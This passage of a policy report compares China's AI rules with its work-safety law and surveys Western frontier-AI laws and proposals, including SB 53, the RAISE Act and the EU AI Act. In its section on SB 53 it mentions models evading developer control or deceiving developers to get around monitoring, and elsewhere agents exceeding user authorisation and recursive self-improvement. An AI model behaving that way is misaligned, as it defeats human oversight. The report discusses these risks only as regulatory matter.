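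Article 58 allows officials to summon a company's legal representative or principal person in charge when they find a relatively significant risk or when an incident has occurred. The company must then fix the problem and eliminate hidden dangers. This gives the head of the company a reason to know about security, but the summons carries no fine. Under Article 59, if a cybersecurity incident causes a workplace accident, officials handle the accident under the Work Safety Law. If an attack on a chemical plant's control system caused an explosion, that law's accident tiers and income-based fines would therefore apply, at least to the plant.

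### Chatbots that act like people

In April 2026 the CAC and four other departments issued measures on human-like interactive AI (人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法), which took effect on 15 July. They cover AI companions and other services that imitate a personality and offer users sustained emotional interaction. They exclude customer service bots, work assistants and teaching tools unless these do the same. *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026) reported the release of the measures as a response to growing risks from such technology.

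Of all the AI rules, these rules come closest to work safety in what they protect. Article 8 forbids content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and flattery that makes users emotionally dependent. If a user shows clear signs that they are about to attempt suicide, the provider must step in and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and must remind anyone who has used the service for two hours without a break to watch the time.

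Article 9 again puts primary responsibility for safety on the company, and Article 10 extends it from launch to shutdown. The company must assess itself when it launches the service or adds human-like features, when new technology brings a major change, when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones, and when it finds risks to national security or the public interest. It then sends the report to the provincial cyberspace office. The assessment has to cover:

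- the company's safety measures and its handling of training data;
- how it recognises and responds to users in extreme distress;
- how many users it has, how old they are and how long they spend on the service;
- protections for minors and the elderly;
- how it deals with complaints;
- whether it has fixed major risks that it or officials found earlier.

The last item resembles the second half of dual prevention, because it covers correction as well as discovery. Provincial officials must review the reports every year and may inspect the company on site. They also check its algorithm filing each year.

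Officials can summon the company's legal representative or principal person in charge, as they can under the Cybersecurity Law, but the measures set no fine for that person. If no other law sets a penalty, a company that refuses to correct a breach, or commits a serious one, has to stop the service and may be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan if the breach harms someone's life or health.

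The measures scale a penalty to human harm, though modestly. If a companion chatbot's failings contributed to a user's suicide, the company would pay at most 200,000 yuan under this rule. A factory responsible for one worker's death pays at least 300,000 yuan, and its head may be fined as well. Comparing only the fines slightly understates the measures' penalties, since closing the service could cost the company far more.

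董慧娟 and 汪彬, in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), criticise the measures for unclear definitions and for not specifying precisely which companies they cover. They want different duties for direct and indirect providers. This distinction matters when a start-up builds an AI companion on another company's model, because either company might be the only one able to correct a dangerous reply. They would also treat a user's mental state as a sign of vulnerability, whereas the measures rely mainly on age.

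### Matches and gaps

The AI rules do not require a written safety duty for every post, and they do not tie any fine to a manager's income. The Cybersecurity Law's steps are only loosely equivalent to the accident tiers. However, generative AI faces stricter checks before launch than most Chinese workplaces do.

| Work-safety rule | Nearest equivalent in the AI rules | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The company has primary responsibility | The same phrase in the 2022, 2023 (deep synthesis) and 2026 measures, often about content or information | Match in form |
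| The head is the first person responsible, with seven listed duties | A summons for the head; a named contact in the algorithm filing | Much weaker |
| A written duty for every post | A responsibility system and named persons for cybersecurity | Missing |
| The company grades risks and keeps correcting hazards | Regular algorithm reviews, security assessments and monitoring of output | Partial match, with no grading by the company |
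| Officials approve designs for mines and dangerous goods | Two rounds of review and testing for public generative AI | Stricter than for most workplaces |
| Duties begin before production | Interim Measures exempt AI not offered to the public | Weaker |
| Four accident tiers based on deaths, injuries and losses | Steps based on the severity of a cybersecurity incident | Loose match, without thresholds |
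| Company fined 300,000 to 100 million yuan after an accident | Up to 200,000 under the AI measures; up to 10 million under the Cybersecurity Law; up to 5% of turnover for personal data | Weaker, except for personal data |
| Head fined 40% to 100% of a year's income | Up to 1 million yuan for people directly responsible | Weaker for high earners; no link to income |
| Head barred from running companies, sometimes for life in the industry | Attackers barred from network jobs; temporary management bans for personal-data violations | Missing for unsafe AI |

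## Did China's AI rules take these duties from work-safety law?

China's AI rules probably did not take their duties directly from work-safety law. The most demanding duties, filing and testing before launch, grew out of internet content control. The wording that the AI rules share with work-safety rules is part of the broader language of the Party and government. But since 2024 Party leaders have grouped AI safety with work safety, so a national AI law could resemble work-safety law more than today's AI rules do.

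### How "primary responsibility" spread

In a 2004 decision, the State Council told companies to carry out their primary responsibility for work safety, and the legislature put the phrase into the Work Safety Law in 2014. By then the Party was also using the phrase outside work safety. In November 2013 the Central Committee gave Party committees primary responsibility for keeping their own organisations free of corruption, with discipline inspectors supervising them. In an April 2016 speech, Xi Jinping divided responsibility for the internet the same way, saying that websites bear primary responsibility for managing online information and that government departments should supervise them.

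Food safety has a similar system. Under the 2015 Food Safety Law, the principal person in charge of a food company is fully responsible for its safety work. Since November 2022 the market regulator has required food companies to appoint safety officers and to check for risks daily, with weekly and monthly reviews. A 2019 State Council regulation also lets officials fine the heads of food companies one to ten times what they earned from the company in the previous year, if a violation is deliberate, egregious or seriously harmful. An income-based fine in a future AI law would therefore not prove that the drafters had copied the Work Safety Law.

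By the time the CAC wrote its algorithm rules, Chinese officials had applied the phrase "primary responsibility" to mines, Party committees, food companies and websites. Work safety was one of the first fields where they used it, so the phrase may have passed from there into the AI rules indirectly. The phrase alone is weak evidence that the drafters had the Work Safety Law in mind.

### The closest match in wording

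There is better evidence of direct borrowing from September 2021. That month, the CAC and eight other bodies issued guiding opinions on governing algorithms (关于加强互联网信息服务算法综合治理的指导意见), in which they told companies to set up a responsibility system for algorithm security and to strengthen "risk prevention and control and hazard inspection and correction" (风险防控和隐患排查治理). The quoted phrase is almost identical to the Work Safety Law's wording on dual prevention, which took effect the same month.

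The main difference is that the Work Safety Law requires *graded* risk control (分级管控). The algorithm provisions that took effect in March 2022 did not restore the grading.

The nine bodies included the market regulator, which enforces food safety and could have supplied the same vocabulary, but not the emergency ministry, which runs the work-safety system. The drafters most likely reused familiar official language without adopting the procedure behind it.

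### Rules written for websites

Providers must file their algorithms if their services have "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability". This phrase is much rarer than "primary responsibility", so it is better evidence of where a rule came from. It appears in the title of the 2018 CAC and police rules on security assessments, which were written for forums, microblogs, chat groups, livestreams and similar services. The phrase reappeared in the 2022 algorithm provisions and, along with the assessment, in the 2023 generative AI measures.

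In its opinions on platforms' primary responsibility for content, also from September 2021, the CAC tells platforms to make a chief editor responsible for reviewing content across all their products. Making a named individual answer for what a service publishes has a precedent in the media, so the CAC did not need to take the idea from work-safety law.

Scholars also trace the AI rules to internet regulation. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes political content control as the main driver of China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and effects on workers in a supporting role. In Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), Dai Xin (戴昕), a vice-dean of Peking University's law school, credited China's experience of regulating social media, online games and e-commerce with producing a set of reusable tools, and did not mention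 factories or mines.

This origin also explains why the Interim Measures exempt AI that is not offered to the public. The low legal rank of the AI measures explains why they lack income-based fines, but not why they lack the head's seven duties or the written duty for every post. A ministry could have copied those duties without creating any new penalty. Drafters who had started from the Work Safety Law would probably have kept at least one of them.

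### AI joins the list of public dangers

Party documents began to mention AI alongside work safety in July 2024. One paragraph of a Central Committee decision that month called for an oversight system for AI safety, better hazard inspection at work, and better ways of tracing responsibility after accidents.

*AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reports that China's government and Party leadership each addressed AI risks in February 2025. On 25 February the government released a revised National Emergency Response Plan, replacing the 2005 version. It lists AI safety among the risks that officials must monitor, alongside animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. On 28 February the Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials, held a study session on building a safer China. It placed AI risks under public security,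 together with disaster prevention, work safety, food and drug safety, and cybersecurity, and called for a shift towards preventing harm in advance.

A second Politburo session, on 25 April 2025, dealt only with AI. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*, the session called for systems for technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response, which were among the most specific safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document on AI up to then.

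These documents came too late to have shaped the 2022 and 2023 rules, so they cannot show whether those rules borrowed from work-safety law. They are better evidence of convergence, though only on some points. The emergency plan gives monitoring work to officials and does not create a new duty for AI companies. The Politburo's emphasis on prevention fits dual prevention well, but it does not support fines based on the number of deaths, which apply only after prevention has failed.

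AI rules could also take accident tiers from emergency management law. The 2007 Emergency Response Law grades natural disasters, accidents and public health emergencies as general, relatively serious, serious or extremely serious, the same four names that work-safety law uses. Those grades guide the official response, whereas work-safety law also uses its tiers to set fines.

### Three versions of a safety framework

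The AI Safety Governance Framework is not binding, but it is the clearest official guide to where China's technical rules are heading. The cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, publishes it under the CAC's guidance and has updated it every September since 2024.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) set out the risks of AI and general ways to address them. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compared it to a declaration and version 2.0 (2025) to an instruction manual. Version 2.0 contains more than 30 measures for the stages of an AI system's life. For instance, a company should be able to return to an earlier version of a model during development, and it should check outside tools for vulnerabilities before deployment.

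Version 2.0 also grades risk in five levels, which SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The first four correspond to the four grades companies use for dangers on water projects and in Shanghai's workplaces, and the fifth shares its name with the top accident tier. This scale resembles the work-safety system more closely than anything in the binding AI rules does.

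The two systems grade different things, however. On a building site, propping up a slope lowers its risk score. Version 2.0 grades an AI system by where people use it, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. A regulator can use the grade to decide which systems to watch, but a company gets no credit for making its system safer, because fixing a fault changes none of these factors. Sheehan and Singer explain that the framework leaves regulators in each sector to adapt the scheme, and that TC260 began recruiting organisations to draft a formal grading standard ten days after publication.

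TC260 published version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two of the bodies that worked on it, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre, and mentions research institutes and companies without naming them. The two named bodies come from internet regulation, but the others may have a wider background.

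The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI is moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that dangers in cyberspace are spreading to the physical world. It also warns that AI may come to improve itself faster than people can foresee or control. The framework gives separate safety guidelines for developing, deploying, running and using a model, and has an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents, which can act on a user's behalf. These guidelines move towards self-inspection and start at the research stage, which the Interim Measures largely leave out.

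The framework provides no legal basis for punishing anyone or holding a named person answerable, but companies have reason to follow it. Wen Yuheng (文禹衡), of China University of Political Science and Law, told the state broadcaster CCTV in *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. A future law could also make the standards based on the framework binding with a single sentence, as Article 11 of the Work Safety Law does for work-safety standards.

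### Agents and their users

In May 2026 the CAC, the planning agency (the National Development and Reform Commission) and the industry ministry issued opinions on AI agents, which China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* (2026) summarises. The opinions sort decisions into those that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation and those that the agent may make alone. Users keep the final say, and an agent may not go beyond what its user has authorised.

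The opinions' three categories divide authority between the user and the software, whereas a work-safety system divides duties among the people in a company. If an agent that is allowed to compare prices also places a large order, it has clearly exceeded its authority under the opinions, but the categories do not identify which manager at the developer should have prevented the order.

The opinions leave penalties mostly to the industry itself, encouraging self-regulation, credit ratings for companies, and disciplinary action for misconduct such as misleading users or hiding defects. The credit ratings resemble the public register of offenders that the Work Safety Law introduced in 2014, since both rely on a company's fear for its reputation. The opinions also support mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, media and public security, which could eventually require companies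 to inspect their own agents.

### What scholars want in an AI law

Chinese scholars have drafted several model AI laws. These have no official status, but they show which existing laws experts draw on when they can design the whole system. One of them, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), has 96 articles and sets special duties for "critical AI". This covers AI in critical infrastructure, AI that greatly affects people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models (general models that others build on) above a certain size or scale of use.

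Developers and providers of critical AI would have to set up a security department and name a person responsible for "AI protection". At least once a year they would have to assess their systems, correct any problems promptly and report to the regulator. They would also need an emergency plan. At first sight this looks like the Work Safety Law with "AI" written in, but the details match the Personal Information Protection Law much more closely:

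| Provision | Scholars' draft | Personal Information Protection Law | Work Safety Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named person | Supervises AI activities and protective measures; the company publishes contact details and reports them to the regulator | The same role for personal data, with the same publication and reporting | The head of the company, with seven duties |
| Top company fine | 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover | 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover | 100 million yuan |
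| Top fine on individuals for breaches or neglect | 1 million yuan | 1 million yuan | 100% of a year's income |
| Management ban | For a period, from senior posts in relevant companies | For a period, from senior posts in relevant companies | Five years from running any company; life in the same industry for grave accidents |

For a company with a turnover of 10 billion yuan, the draft's maximum fine would be 500 million yuan, five times the Work Safety Law's. The company's head would face a fine of at most 1 million yuan, and only if directly responsible. The draft includes named responsible persons and self-inspection, but its fines do not rise in steps with the harm. Officials must consider the consequences when setting a fine, but the incident grades in Article 63 determine only the emergency response.

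The yearly assessment has a parallel in the Cybersecurity Law, which requires operators of critical infrastructure to test their networks every year. One provision, Article 51, may come partly from work-safety law. It requires companies to plan, build and use security measures at the same time as the AI itself. The Work Safety Law has a similar rule for the safety facilities of new projects. Environmental law and the Cybersecurity Law also have similar rules, and the Cybersecurity Law's wording is the closest.

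Article 93 would let officials reduce or waive penalties for a company and its managers if the company had an effective compliance system, cooperated with investigators and corrected the problem. Criminal penalties could also be reduced if the offenders admitted guilt. This would give companies a strong reason to inspect themselves. Officials would have to decide whether a system that failed to prevent a violation was "effective", so a company would want extensive records to argue that it was. A factory head who has carried out all seven duties has a similar defence, but the Work Safety Law does not offer a general waiver to companies that broke the rules.

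The draft excludes AI research and free, open-source AI. A company could avoid the duties for critical AI by releasing its most capable model as free, open-source AI, even though anyone could then copy the model and the company could not recall it. The open-source exclusion would matter a great deal in China. Phoenix's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) cites research by MIT and Hugging Face which found that Chinese open models accounted for 17.1% of global downloads over the past year, against 15.8% for American ones.

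The Supreme People's Court has also favoured open-source developers. Its opinion on AI disputes, issued on 7 September 2026, makes liability depend on fault and exempts them, as Shen Weixing (申卫星) of Tsinghua University explained in CCTV's *人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026). Shen said the biggest worry during drafting was that rules might hold back innovation.

A group led by Zhou Hui (周辉) at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released the third version of its model AI law in March 2025. The draft would require licences for high-risk uses and protect people who report serious dangers or falsified safety assessments. Concordia AI notes that it forbids retaliation and sets penalties for it, which the Work Safety Law's chapter on liability does not. Concordia AI compares the clause to draft laws in California and suggests that China and California may be learning from each other, so this protection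 may have come from abroad, even though it would also suit a factory.

Two proposals from 2026 would require less of companies or postpone more of the rules. Zhejiang University's draft, published in October, responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many pre-launch procedures, according to Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026). Scholars at Nanjing University proposed a short "basic law" that would leave the details to later regulations, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). Provisions on named persons and penalties might then appear only years after the law.

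### The official timetable

In March 2025 the national legislature's standing committee promised only to strengthen its research on AI legislation. That October it added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. On 11 May 2026 the State Council published a legislative plan that called for faster work on a comprehensive law for the "healthy development" of AI. In its own plan, published the same day, the standing committee told the relevant bodies to research and draft AI legislation, which it would consider if circumstances allowed.

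On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng (王若蒙), an official at the planning agency, said that China would speed up "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation and draw on its own experience of governing AI. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported this and noted that China still had no national AI law. On 6 November the standing committee passed several laws and amended 15 others. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists the main ones, and none is an AI law, although legislators did ratify an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization.

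Wang also said that safety standards and ethical rules would cover AI's whole life cycle. If the law makes such standards binding from the start of development, it could apply to the Hangzhou laboratory whose unreleased model the Interim Measures exempt. Phoenix reported that Wang wanted developers and operators to strengthen risk management and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative. Such disclosure resembles the duties to report major hazards and accidents at work. Its effect will depend on whom companies must tell, how quickly, and what happens if they don't.

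In the same statement, Wang promised to lighten the burden on companies through transition periods, official guidance and regulatory sandboxes, where they can test products with more room for error. Wang's remarks therefore point towards self-inspection and disclosure, with no promise of personal liability for company heads or penalties that increase with the harm caused.

In Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026), Li Shiliang (李世亮), a member of the national legislature and president of the Sichuan lawyers' association, called for tougher legal liability for those who develop and control AI. Zhi Zhenfeng (支振锋), of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Legal Daily in July 2026 that China should in time move algorithm filing and safety assessment from ministry rules into higher-ranking law, and settle how responsibility is divided among developers, providers and users. Zhi's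 main reason was to give the rules more authority. The change would also remove the legal limit on the fines that ministry measures can set, so legislators could choose penalties as heavy as those in the Work Safety Law.

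## What must frontier AI developers do under Western laws and proposals?

Western laws on frontier AI mainly require developers to write down how they manage catastrophic risk, follow what they wrote and report serious incidents. These duties fall on the company, and no Western law in force requires a chief executive to sign for a model's safety. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that came close to requiring this, and British law holds individual bank executives responsible in a similar way.

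California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have enacted duties for frontier developers, but the New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect yet.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who has the fullest duties | Time to report a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
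| New York, RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | As in California | 72 hours |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Starts 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Providers of models trained on more than 10^25 operations | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |

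The computing thresholds, such as 10^26, count the arithmetic operations used in training. Like the chemical quantities that define China's major danger sources, these figures are hard to dispute. But a full tank holds twice as much poison as a half-full one, whereas a model trained with twice the computing power is not necessarily twice as dangerous. Better methods also let companies reach the same ability with less computing power. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's definitions.

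### The signature that California dropped

California first tried to regulate frontier developers with SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, the developer would have had to secure it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, write a safety protocol and put senior staff in charge of compliance.

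The developer also had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence law, under which a court asks what a careful developer would have done. The standard therefore rises as the industry learns more, but a developer cannot be sure in advance that it has done enough.

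SB 1047 would have required the developer to hire an outside auditor every year and send the state's attorney general an annual statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. American law is already tougher on financial reports. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies must certify these reports, and a wilfully false certificate can mean up to 20 years in prison. An earlier draft of SB 1047, reproduced by the legislative database LegiPlex, would have created a government division to review annual certification reports. Wiener removed the division and the threat of perjury charges in August 2024.

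For most breaches, the attorney general could have sought a fine only if the breach had caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat offence. Like China's accident fines, the penalty depended mostly on harm, but its maximum depended on the cost of computing power rather than the number of deaths.

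Supporters, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, saw the bill as a bare minimum for technology this powerful. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it. Critics worried most about open models, since a developer cannot control what people do with weights it has released. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the most expensive models regardless of how people used them, and could give the public a false sense of security. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), Newsom then convened experts to propose a different approach. The law that followed does not include the bill's reasonable-care duty or its signature requirement.

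### California: keeping your own promises

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text of that law. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
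- carried out a cyberattack, or what would be a serious crime if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could pose such a risk, what it does about the risk, how it protects unreleased weights and how it uses outside assessors. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

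The framework must also cover models that the developer uses internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from that use. The Hangzhou laboratory with the unreleased model is exempt under China's Interim Measures, but it would have to send these summaries if it were in San Francisco and had enough revenue.

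The company must check itself, but largely by its own standards. SB 53 requires it to describe its danger thresholds but does not set any. Because the state can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, cautious lawyers have reason to keep the promises vague. Publishing the frameworks is supposed to counter this, since researchers, journalists and rivals can see which developers promised least. But developers may redact trade secrets and security details, as long as they describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

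The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. It applies to a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework, whether or not anyone is hurt. A developer that followed its framework and reported on time would owe nothing under this law even after a disaster, though victims could still sue under other laws. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic facts about new models, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

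The definition of a reportable incident includes the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer could discover that a foreign government had copied its best model and have no duty under this definition to report it. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, even if no one is harmed, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

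SB 53 does not name a responsible individual or require a signature. Its strongest protection for individuals covers whistleblowers whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. A large developer must give these employees an anonymous reporting channel and share their reports with its officers and directors every quarter, which would make it hard for a chief executive to claim ignorance. If such an employee shows that reporting contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. China's Work Safety Law forbids retaliation against safety managers but gives them no protections this concrete.

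Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents SB 53 as a way to build the evidence for future regulation without halting a valuable technology. That is a fair defence of a first law, but it is less reassuring if a dangerous model appears before the evidence has been gathered, because SB 53 gives officials no power to stop a release.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature originally wanted stricter rules than California's. The RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required their safety protocols to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after lawmakers agreed to amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*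 (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment, signed in March 2026, replaced the whole text with one modelled on California's. It also changed the threshold from one based on computing costs to one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Pozza, Scott and White point out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that New York's 72-hour deadline is one-fifth as long as California's. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. It has to renew the statement every two years, and sooner if the model changes owner or the information materially changes. This requirement is closer to China's algorithm filing than anything in California's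 law, but the section doesn't describe a test that a model has to pass.

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive these statements and can write further rules. The department mainly supervises banks and insurers, and its cybersecurity rules already require them to file a yearly compliance notice signed by their highest-ranking executive and their chief information security officer. Officials used to collecting these signatures might want them from AI companies too, although the RAISE Act does not require them.

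As in California, false statements and missing reports can lead to penalties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, published when Hochul signed the act, gave the maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The firm's note on the amendment gives $1 million per violation.

Illinois went further on checking compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes its act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, as the first state law to require a yearly independent audit of large developers. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). An auditor who tests a company against its own framework can only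 confirm that it kept its promises, however vague they are. The company also hires the auditor, just as Chinese factories hire the firms that certify them.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as "substantially harmonized" and as a de facto national standard, so the penalty triggers in Illinois are probably close to California's. Dougherty (2026) reported that Illinois lawmakers estimate the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market. Companies would still prefer one federal law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that American and foreign rules have enough in common to form the basis for one, since many require the same measures, including a safety framework, its publication and risk assessment.

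### The European Union

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act has no revenue test. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

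Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must:

- evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

This is a duty to reduce risk as well as describe it, and the American state laws largely avoid imposing one. The Act leaves the method open, but companies can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to write a framework before release, define in advance what level of risk they will accept, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks;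 and harmful manipulation of people.

The Code's reporting deadlines depend on the type of incident. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. This grading by type of harm resembles China's accident tiers, but the Code's grades determine only how fast the company must report. The head of a Chinese factory has one hour to report an accident.

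The Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* supports interpreting the reporting duty to cover them, partly because the Code includes them. If courts disagree, a developer that has not signed the Code could leave a theft unreported.

The Code comes closer than any of the American laws to specifying who inside the company is responsible. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and auditing systemic risk. The Code suggests, for example, that a head of research or product should be responsible for managing the risks, and that another executive with no stake in those business lines should monitor them. This resembles a small part of the all-staff responsibility system, but it covers only the top of the company, and the company chooses the people. The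 Act also requires a developer based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it whom the AI Office can contact, a role much like that of the algorithm security responsible person in China.

The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently breaking the Act's rules for these models. It can also fine a company for refusing to hand over documents or give it access to a model. As in California, the fines don't depend on anyone being hurt. Executives who ignored the risks would not be fined under these provisions.

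OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Meta still has to comply with the Act, but must show the Commission in its own way that it does.

### Amodei's outline

In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive outlined what a federal law for frontier developers might contain. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises the five parts:

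1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
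4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
5. The law controls how quickly AI capabilities advance across the industry.

A speed limit on AI development could be a waiting period before a company may use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has set itself 14.

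These proposals are far stricter than SB 53. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026), the second part of the investor Parekh's commentary, compares the power to stop training to a licence to train. Amodei would treat a frontier model as China treats a new mine, whose design officials must approve before anyone digs. The company would check itself, and outsiders would check it too. However, none of the five principles makes a particular executive answerable, and the outline relies more on blocking dangerous work than on punishing anyone afterwards.

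Amodei leaves punishment partly to the courts. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argues that companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that complying with an AI law should not shield them. SB 1047 tried to write this standard into statute, but Amodei would leave it to lawsuits. He also wants a federal law to set mainly minimum requirements that states can add to. Anthropic's earlier *Policy on the AI Exponential* had accepted that federal law could override state law on the specific safety functions the federal law covered.

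David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December, meaning that an established company wants rules that it can afford and its rivals cannot. Anthropic has just gone public, which gives it a large financial interest in how the rules turn out. Mandatory testing and resident evaluators would probably burden a newcomer more than Anthropic. But the waiting period would most hurt the company with the strongest model, and Amodei wants the government, not the industry, to decide what to block. Whether the charge is fair depends a lot on details the outline leaves open, especially who licenses the testers and how large a company must be before the duties apply.

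Karpf (2026) raised a different objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to an essay Amodei published in September. Karpf welcomed the warning about commercial races but did not think the industry could restrain itself, whatever its leaders believed. Amodei had compared outside evaluators at Anthropic to bank supervisors. Karpf replied, in a newsletter on the same subject, that bank supervision works only because serious government penalties back it. The November outline partly addresses this objection because it would give officials the power to stop a model.

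Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's safety standards are "woefully inadequate" but agreed with Amodei on liability and on letting states go further. The political prospects are poor for now. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Democrats will control Congress from January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation they passed.

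### A ban with prison sentences

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* on 23 September 2026, and it has not become law. According to their summary, the bill would outlaw any AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive ability across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also halt advanced AI development until a new federal department had written rules and set up a process for reviewing models.

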